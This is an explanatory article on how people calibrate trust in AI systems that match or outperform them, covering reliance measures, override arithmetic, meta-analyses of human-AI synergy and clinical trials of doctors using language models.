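# Explaining AI systems that match or outperform people, and calibrating trust in them

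## What changes when a system is better than the person using it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match the people who use them at many specific tasks and outperform them at some. A doctor who asks one for a diagnosis, or a patient who photographs a mole, may be getting advice from a source with a better record than their own. This raises practical questions about what such a system should explain to its users and how they can learn to trust it in proportion to its reliability.

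Psychologists and engineers have spent decades studying how people work with automatic machinery, mostly in cockpits, on ships and in industrial plants, and much of the vocabulary of this subject comes from them. They typically studied a machine that handled routine work and a trained operator who stepped in when it failed. That model is a poor fit for an *outperforming system*, one whose average results on a defined task are better than those of the people who would otherwise do it. Its users still notice some of its failures, but they also mistake many of its correct answers for failures, and catching a real error can feel the same to them as rejecting a correct answer.

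### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which much later work builds on, distinguishes trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's output or handing it the task. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to engage it. Self-confidence also affects reliance, and it can mislead. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, although the system copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

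People can rely on automation too much or too little. The usual names for these errors, *misuse* and *disuse*, come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. A third term, *abuse*, applies when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers, which put the benefits of automation at risk.

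Researchers on AI advice have since applied these ideas to individual decisions rather than general habits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a user follows it every time. By these definitions, the user has over-relied five times. The user may still have acted sensibly, because if nothing visible marked out those five cases and the user's own guesses are worse than the system's, no other policy would have served them better. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* takes a stricter view, under which someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying, and reliance is appropriate only if the user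 can tell correct advice from incorrect, an ability called *discrimination*.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. Beyond a good match on average, they want trust to have resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to the right function at the right moment. For example, someone with such trust might trust a translation program with a menu but not with a contract, or trust a driving aid less once it starts to snow.

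Lee and See name three kinds of information on which a person can base such trust. *Performance* is what the system achieves, as its record shows. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for, and whether the present use falls within that intent. Trust based on several of these tends to be steadier than trust based on one. When an AI system outperforms its users, these sources often support trust unevenly, since the system's record may be excellent while few users, and sometimes not even the developers, can follow its process.

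People often use three terms for access to that process interchangeably. An *explanation* is information given to a person about why a system produced a particular output. *Transparency* applies to the whole system and means that its makers disclose what data they trained it on, how they tested it and where they know it fails. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from input to output, either because its designers kept it simple or because researchers have learned to read its internal workings. A system with very little interpretability can still produce fluent explanations, but it is hard to know whether they are true.

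### What "better than people" means

"Better than people" means better on average, on a defined task, by a stated measure. Each qualification matters when interpreting a comparison that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published in *Science* in April 2026. They gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients in Boston and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. According to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), the model did better overall than two experienced physicians who had the same information.

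The AI's lead over the doctors depended on how much was known about the patient. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* gives 67% for the AI at triage against 50–55% for the doctors, and 82% against 70–79% once more was known. The lead also depended on the measure. Eastern Eye describes the 67% as right answers, while the figure in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) also counts diagnoses that were close to correct. The task was narrower than a doctor's, because the model worked from text alone and could not see or hear the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. In breast screening, the large trial of AI published in January 2026 measured radiologists working with the system rather than the AI alone. None of this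 makes the emergency result small, and OpenAI has since replaced the model tested, o1, several times.

The main difficulty is that a system that is better than a person on average can still be wrong in many cases where the person is right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven clinical studies in which experts gave a first answer alone, then saw an AI's answer, then made a final decision. In one of them, clinicians from across Europe judged short colonoscopy videos for potential bleeding. The AI was right 83% of the time and the clinicians' first answers were right 73% of the time. But in the 852 judgements where the AI was wrong, the clinician's first answer had been right 485 times, or 57%.

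The record on similar cases may be the best information a user has about the case in hand. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued against this kind of inference in 1942. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or he won't, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which. That is fair as far as it goes, but a user who does not know all the causes still has to act.

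### When the machine looks wrong

The traditional advice to users of automation was to stay in charge and use their own judgement when the machine looked wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the substance of this advice into a design standard in 2003. *Automation*, a chapter of that standard, requires that a system not take the user out of command, and recommends that the user be able to override it unless there is no time for a human decision. The FAA's reasons were that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation can fail.

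As a rule about accuracy, the advice is sound while the person is the more accurate of the two. Take a question with two possible answers. When person and machine disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the person's accuracy, *m* the machine's, and *d* the share of cases on which they disagree. The cases where they agree add equally to both scores, so the whole difference between *m* and *p* comes from the disagreements. The machine is therefore right in this fraction of them:

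1/2 + (*m* − *p*) / (2*d*)

If the machine is more accurate than the person, it is right in more than half of their disagreements, regardless of how the errors are distributed. In the colonoscopy study, the AI was about ten percentage points more accurate than the humans and disagreed with them in 29% of judgements, so it was right in 68% of the disagreements.

A user who always keeps their own answer has accuracy *p*, and one who always accepts the AI's has accuracy *m*. To do better than *m*, the user has to override the AI selectively and be right more often than wrong when they do. Campagner and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when the AI is more accurate than the user, provided that the user never rejects an answer on which both agree. The colonoscopy clinicians did not meet it, because they kept their own answer in 1,059 of 1,510 disagreements and were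 right in 410 (39%) of those 1,059. Their final decisions were right 78% of the time, which was better than their accuracy alone but worse than the AI's.

The same condition failed in all four studies where the AI outperformed the clinicians and held in the three where the clinicians did better. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong system erodes people's willingness to correct it. But in those four studies the clinicians overrode the AI in between 68% and 87% of disagreements, which suggests that they were willing to correct it but were wrong too often when they did. The AI in all four was simulated, so clinicians might treat a real product with a known record differently. The results in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which cover ten datasets, fit this second explanation. People tended to keep their first judgement whether the opposing AI advice was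 right or wrong, although right advice was far more common.

"Looks wrong" also becomes a less reliable sign of error as a system improves. A user's suspicion works like an alarm for the machine's errors, and Parasuraman and Riley had already pointed out that when designers set an alarm without considering how rare the event is, most of its alerts are false. Suppose a system is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and a fairly perceptive user suspects 60% of its errors and only 10% of its correct answers. The user then suspects 30 errors and 95 correct answers, so the suspicion is right about one time in four. If the system improves until it is right in 990 cases, the same user suspects 6 errors and 99 correct answers. The user is as perceptive as before, but the suspicion is now right only about one time in eighteen.

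Much of the old advice still applies when the system is more accurate. Responsibility does not depend on who is more accurate, and the right to override a system differs from a rule about when to use that right. Suspicion can still be a good reason to look again or ask a colleague. Some overrides also rest on a fact the system never received. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight but has no input for the leg he broke this morning. But given the arithmetic, people can no longer assume that a feeling of disagreement is enough evidence by itself to override the system.

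### What the user can do without the system

How exposed a user is to all this depends on what they could do on their own, and three situations call for different remedies.

Some users can do the task themselves. The emergency physicians in the Boston comparison, for example, diagnose patients every day without AI. They can compare the system's answer with their own, and they may know things about the patient that aren't in the record. Knowing when to override the system is especially a problem for users like these, because they have the most reason to override it.

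Other users cannot do the task but can check the result. A mathematician may not know how to prove a conjecture, but if an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can check each step. This is *verification*, which means establishing that an output is correct without relying on the system that produced it. A user who can verify an answer depends much less on trust in the system and on its record.

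Other users can neither do the task themselves nor check the AI's answer. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 images of skin lesions to each of 418 people from a representative UK sample. Each image came with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, a map of the pixels that had influenced it most, and an outline of the lesion drawn by human experts. Laypeople cannot diagnose melanoma from such an image or tell whether someone else's diagnosis is right. Participants could compare the map with the experts' outline to see whether the influential pixels lay on the lesion, but the comparison couldn't show whether the diagnosis was right. They also had trouble distinguishing between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

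When a system is better than the person using it, that person has to look beyond the individual case for reasons to trust it. People already do this with human experts. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom the public trusts because of the profession's education and regulation, and seldom because anyone has assessed the particular engineer.

Whether someone can do a task without the system, or check the system's answer, depends on both the person and the task. A dermatologist, unlike most patients, can diagnose a skin lesion herself and check the diagnosis with a biopsy. This can also change over time, as when a doctor who can't check a diagnosis at triage has the test results by the next morning.

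## How can we tell whether someone trusts a system the right amount?

To tell whether someone's trust is calibrated, researchers have to measure both the trust and the system's reliability. Reliability is easier to measure, since anyone who knows the right answers can count how often the system gives them. To measure trust, researchers either ask people how much they trust the system or watch what they do with its advice, and the two methods often give different results.

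### Asking people

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) had people rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. Sixteen used a standard questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, and some used a single question that the researchers wrote themselves.

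A trust score of six out of seven is hard to interpret, because no point on the scale corresponds to a system that is right 90% of the time. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often dealt with this by comparing groups. If people rated a reliable system as more trustworthy than an unreliable one, the researchers counted their trust as calibrated. But people can rank two systems correctly and still trust both too much.

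Ratings are also only a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI explained about 18% of the variation in how much they agreed with its advice (a correlation of 0.425). Behaviour alone can also make people seem to trust a system when they don't. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending but still bases sentences on it, because she has no alternative or wants to pass on the responsibility.

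### Watching what they do

The simplest behavioural measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. User A follows all 90 right answers and rejects all 10 wrong ones. User B follows 81 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the AI 90% of the time, but A ends with 100 correct answers and B with 82, because B follows right and wrong answers at the same rate and so shows no ability to tell them apart.

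Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe this as the difference between the quantity and the quality of reliance. Someone who follows 90 of these 100 answers can get anywhere from 80 to 100 right, depending on which ten they reject. A new product feature could therefore improve people's accuracy by making them agree more often with a good system, without making them better at spotting its errors.

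The agreement rate also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI. To identify these cases, researchers record people's answers both before and after the advice, as in the colonoscopy study. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies. Final agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but the AI's influence, measured as the rise in agreement after clinicians saw its advice, varied a good deal between studies. With MRI scans, the odds that a clinician would keep a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds of switching to the right one.

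The switch fraction doesn't distinguish A from B either. Suppose that, before seeing the AI's answers, both were right in the same 80 cases, 70 that the AI also got right and all 10 that it got wrong. Each then disagreed with the AI in 30 cases and switched to its answer in 20, a switch fraction of 67%. Of those disagreements, A switched in the 20 where the AI was right, while B switched in 11 where it was right and 9 where it was wrong.

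When the answers are numbers, researchers use the *weight of advice*, the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance they could have moved:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone values a house at £200,000, sees an AI's estimate of £300,000 and changes their own to £250,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0.5 whether the house was worth £300,000 or £190,000, so it also doesn't measure whether changing the estimate was a good idea.

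### Correct reliance on the AI and on oneself

Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two measures to count good and bad switches separately. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept the right answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. User A scores 100% on both. User B scores 55% on relative AI reliance (11 of 20) and 10% on relative self-reliance (1 of 10).

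The figures for self-reliance and AI reliance have to be read together, because a person can get a perfect score on the first by never changing their mind, or on the second by accepting all the advice. Someone who switches at random gets figures that add up to about 100%, so only a total clearly above that is evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad.

Read this way, the results of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment look less encouraging than the researchers suggest. They asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The 100 people who received the AI's advice without explanations kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where it was right and the AI was wrong (their relative self-reliance), and in 70% of the cases where it was wrong and the AI was right (so their relative AI reliance was 30%). The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could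 recognise wrong advice, but these people mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was right, as people did across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*.

Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. As a result, neither measure includes cases in which the AI confirms a doctor's mistaken diagnosis.

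Relative self-reliance is also hard to measure for strong systems, because it is calculated only from the AI's errors and strong systems make few. The hotel-review AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gave them enough errors to count, but it also meant that the AI's advice on those reviews was no more accurate than guessing. The procedure is also somewhat artificial. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real jobs nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's, and that people who do may become anchored to their initial decision.

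### How much better could the user have done?

Counting a user's mistakes doesn't show how many were avoidable. It can also lead to contradictory diagnoses, as Guo, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But researchers who score such experiments case by case have found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong answers, which they call over-reliance.

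Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given all this, and picks the likelier one. This decision-maker's expected score is the *rational benchmark*. The *rational baseline* is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. The gap between the two scores is the most that anyone could gain by deciding case by case which answer to follow.

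In this framework, a user's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI. Users over-rely if their level is above the ideal decision-maker's and under-rely if it is below. Guo and colleagues divide the user's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. The *reliance loss* is how far the ideal decision-maker's score drops when it must follow the AI exactly as often as the user did, but can still choose the best cases for doing so. The *discrimination loss* is the remainder, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

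Suppose the 100 questions contain enough information to identify the AI's ten errors. The benchmark is then 100 correct answers, and the baseline is 90. The table adds User C, who gives the same first answers as A and B but then accepts all of the AI's answers.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Switch fraction | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 55% | 100% |
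| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Final correct answers | 100 | 82 | 90 |
| Answers lost by relying too much or too little | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Answers lost by failing to tell cases apart | 0 | 18 | 0 |

User B relies on the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but still does worse than User C, who relies on it too often. If the questions gave no clue about when the AI was wrong, the benchmark would fall to 90 and no one could do better than User C.

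Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the people's own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. It still fairly represents what happens when someone uses a system that is much better than they are.

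Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations had not helped. A reanalysis found that nearly all of the missed gain came from following the AI on the wrong questions rather than from following it too often overall, so a general warning to trust it less would not have achieved much.

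In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own before seeing it. In the second group, how often people relied on the AI was closer to ideal, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

These estimates are rough. Guo and colleagues' method of calculating the benchmark overstates what anyone could achieve, and therefore the discrimination loss, although a more cautious calculation led them to the same conclusions. The ideal decision-maker also extracts all the relevant information from a case, which a patient looking at a photograph of a mole can't do. A large discrimination loss therefore doesn't show that a user was careless or could have learned to do better.

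### What studies measure in practice

Most research on trust in AI uses cruder methods than these. Wischnewski and colleagues report that most studies do not explicitly distinguish trust (an attitude) from reliance (a behaviour). *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered research from 2012 to 2022 and found that researchers had no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confused it with appropriate reliance. Eckhardt and colleagues call the state of research on reliance "rather chaotic and unstructured".

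Confusing people's opinion of a system with their willingness to take its advice matters because one can change without the other. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Researchers who had used only a questionnaire would have missed the second result and reported a success.

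Some studies don't compare trust with reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 studies that did, and only two were medical. Many of the health papers they excluded had tried to increase people's trust regardless of what the system could do. Only 18 of the 96 studies compared people's behaviour with an ideal.

Research practice has improved since. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments, most from 2023 to 2025, that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. But 20 of the 22 recruited novices, often for tasks outside their knowledge, and seven used a simulated AI. These experiments are therefore better evidence about laypeople than about experts like the emergency physicians in Boston.

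### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Every measure of correct reliance requires a right answer to compare people's decisions with. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that many decisions people now consult AI about have no such answer, and that calibrated trust is therefore the wrong general goal. In the paper's example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The usual measures would count this as appropriate reliance because the advice was correct and the hiker followed it. They don't account for whether the hiker needed the shortest path, or whether it would have been better to wait or turn back.

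Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the options and their possible consequences are known, even if the probabilities are not. In a *large-world* problem, some options or consequences are unknown or unknowable, and people may work out what they want only as they deliberate. An AI can influence what they want, and so change the standard by which they would judge it. Following its advice is a form of delegation, but people can also handle uncertainty by applying a rule or taking small steps. They think an AI might help more by clarifying the person's goals and options than by recommending a choice to accept or reject.

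One reply is that trust calibration only needs a better formal basis, such as the framework of Guo and colleagues. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. A stronger reply comes from a 2025 paper by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, two of whom also worked on the framework. As Benk and Sokol summarise it, if a study doesn't fully specify the decision problem, researchers can describe what people did but can't rigorously conclude that they were wrong. Likewise, nobody can call the hiker's decision bad without some idea of what a good one would have been.

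The older concept of calibrated trust also covers more than its critics allow. Lee and See wanted people to trust a system for the right functions, and a hiker who trusts the tool about distance but not about shelter does that. Benk and Sokol's criticism of the experiments is more convincing. Most experiments score people on whether they accept or reject isolated recommendations, so they can't detect when someone trusts a system for the wrong function.

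They accept that calibration is a useful goal for well-defined problems, including those where a system can be shown to outperform people. Researchers can use the same right answers to compare an AI with doctors and to measure whether doctors rely on the AI correctly.

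## Does a person improve the decisions of a system that outperforms them?

A person who can override a system may make its results better or worse. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and its user overrides it 100 times, correcting 20 errors and reversing 80 right answers. Together they get 950 + 20 − 80 = 890 cases right, or 89%, while the AI alone would have got 95%. The user may not notice the loss, because 20 of the overrides did prevent a mistake.

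Overrides help only if the person is right more often than the AI in the cases they override. With two possible answers, the person must be right in more than half of those cases, and the colonoscopy clinicians were not. When a question has many possible answers, as a diagnosis does, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Overrides can then help even if fewer than half are right, as long as they correct more answers than they spoil.

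The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. Let *m* be the AI's accuracy, *s* the share of its errors that the user corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the user reverses. The overrides help if *s*(1 − *m*) is greater than *fm*, or in other words if

*s* / *f* > *m* / (1 − *m*)

For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side is 19, so a user improves on the AI's accuracy only if they are more than 19 times as likely to correct an error as to reverse a right answer. The user above corrected 40% of the errors and reversed about 8% of the right answers, a ratio of nearly 5. That would improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time, where the ratio only has to exceed 4. At 99% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 99, and even a user who never made a mistake could add only one percentage point.

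### Augmentation and synergy

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, indicate how often people manage this. Both distinguish *augmentation*, where a person does better with an AI than alone, from *synergy*, where the two together do better than either alone. (Many papers call synergy *complementarity*.) If the user in the example would have scored 80% without the AI, the pair's 89% is augmentation without synergy.

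The results are given as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary, lets researchers pool experiments that measured different things, such as accuracy and speed. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small and about 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

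*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The pair outperformed both when the person was the stronger partner (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), although people still did considerably better than they did alone.

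One experiment in the analysis shows the split especially clearly because the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same across different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. This is consistent with the override condition, since someone who is barely better than chance at recognising fake reviews has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

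All these experiments date from before the middle of 2023, and few used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI alone, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The augmentation was 0.53 and the synergy −0.35. The loss is therefore not limited to older AI systems, but there is much less evidence for it than a reader might expect from 420 papers. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and the synergy figure comes from 171 results in those 54. Without eight experiments that had unusual results, the synergy is −0.20. Results also varied so much between experiments that neither average is a good forecast for a particular product.

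AI agents did nearly all the work of the newer analysis. They searched for papers, read them and extracted the figures, and they are due to repeat this as new papers appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different developer check random samples of the same size. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are encouraging, but the checks were small and the two models may make the same mistakes. The agents included only peer-reviewed papers in English, which excludes recent work still awaiting review.

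Differences between the experiments may explain when people and AI do well together. In the newer analysis, AI helped people more when it was better than they were, which happened mostly in decision tasks. Augmentation was also larger when the AI gave explanations, and both augmentation and synergy were larger when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as leads for future experiments, because they tested many of them one at a time and the features overlap. For example, an experiment that divides the work may also differ from others in its participants or its task.

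Which comparison matters depends on the alternative. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, augmentation is the relevant measure, and AI generally provides it. If the AI could do the task alone, the losses in synergy show how much worse the results are when a person is in charge of the final answer, at least on the outcomes researchers measured. These did not include long-term effects such as loss of skill.

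### What synergy requires

A person can improve on a more accurate AI's decisions only if the person is sometimes right when the AI is wrong. In practice, this condition is usually met. In the colonoscopy study that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, at least one of the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer was right in 93% of judgements. Someone who always knew which of the two to follow would have beaten the AI by almost ten percentage points. The clinicians did worse than the AI because they could not tell well enough which answer was right when the two differed.

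*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) discusses an account by Hemmer and colleagues of why a person and an AI make different errors. They may process the same information differently, or they may have different information. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe even if nobody has written it down. Many experiments remove this advantage by giving the person and the AI the same image or text, and so may underestimate what a doctor adds at the bedside. However, information the AI lacks helps only when it bears on a case that the AI would otherwise get wrong.

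The person and the AI also need a way to combine their judgements that draws on something about the case. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on each partner's overall accuracy cannot, in general, produce synergy. For example, always following the more accurate partner gives exactly that partner's accuracy. Among the seven clinical studies, the largest gain came when orthopaedic specialists checked spinal X-rays for fractures. Alone, the specialists were right 79% of the time and the AI 78%, while the specialists' final answers with the AI were right 88% of the time. When the two partners are equally accurate, a person who settles disagreements even slightly better than chance will be more accurate than either partner alone.

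Ferrario and colleagues caution that nobody can establish that a pair has achieved synergy until the correct answers are known, so a doctor can't tell from a good past record whom to believe about the next patient. They also point out that the usual definition of synergy ignores the time a person spends. A pair that is one percentage point more accurate than the AI has achieved synergy even if the person spent twice as long on each case.

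### Doctors with a better adviser

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on how experts use advice from a stronger system. In an experiment that Agarwal and colleagues first reported in 2023, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. According to a summary in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists by one measure and 90% by another, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers attributed this to *automation neglect*, meaning that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Predictions helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist wasn't, but made radiologists less accurate when the AI was unsure.

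Doctors can now consult language models for advice on almost any case. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap in performance between model and doctor among the recent randomised trials. In it, 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists in France, diagnosed difficult written cases. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the clinician's first three. Some clinicians worked without AI, while others gave an answer, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could then revise.

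The table lists this trial alongside two earlier ones. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI on a diagnosis. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources, and Sánchez (2026) reports the scores from that trial in *Augmentation or erosion?* The trials used different cases and scoring, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

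| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the kidney trial, the clinicians lost more than half of the possible gain by rejecting good advice. GPT-5 had the right diagnosis in 178 cases that the clinician had got wrong, and the clinician corrected 85 of them. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The AI group got only 25.4% of its first answers right, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, possibly because clinicians who knew that suggestions were coming made less effort. The fair measure of the AI's benefit is therefore the 20-point gap in final accuracy between the groups, rather than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

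*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found doctors more open to advice. In its trial, 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with a language model. They adopted about 64% of correct recommendations (relative AI reliance) and resisted about 64% of incorrect ones (relative self-reliance). These rates would total 100% if doctors adopted correct and incorrect advice equally often. They totaled about 129%, so the doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the advice came with a supporting citation, doctors adopted 77% of correct recommendations, compared with 34% without one, but resisted only 35% of incorrect ones, compared with 92%. The total fell from 126% to 112%, which means that citations mainly persuaded doctors to agree, whether or not the advice was correct.

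Training may matter too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a low-resource setting, where doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave a correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without it. By contrast, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which a language model made diagnosing rheumatic diseases faster but no more accurate. On the whole, doctors do better with these models than without them, but in the trials that also tested the model alone, it did better than the doctors using it.

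Most of these trials used written or simulated cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Half of the officers had a language model in their record system that checked their notes and alerted them to problems it detected. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients with AI. The trial rules out a large benefit, but it can't rule out a small one because so few treatments failed.

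The officers often disregarded good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' choice justified in only 28%. The officers' notes contained more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, so the advice had some effect, but patients' outcomes did not measurably change.

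In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each patient, received a language model's feedback and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient, and the researchers compared the health worker's plan with the doctor's. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, but on average their plans came no closer to the doctors'. They were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation that matched the doctor's decision than one that didn't.

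### Dividing the work

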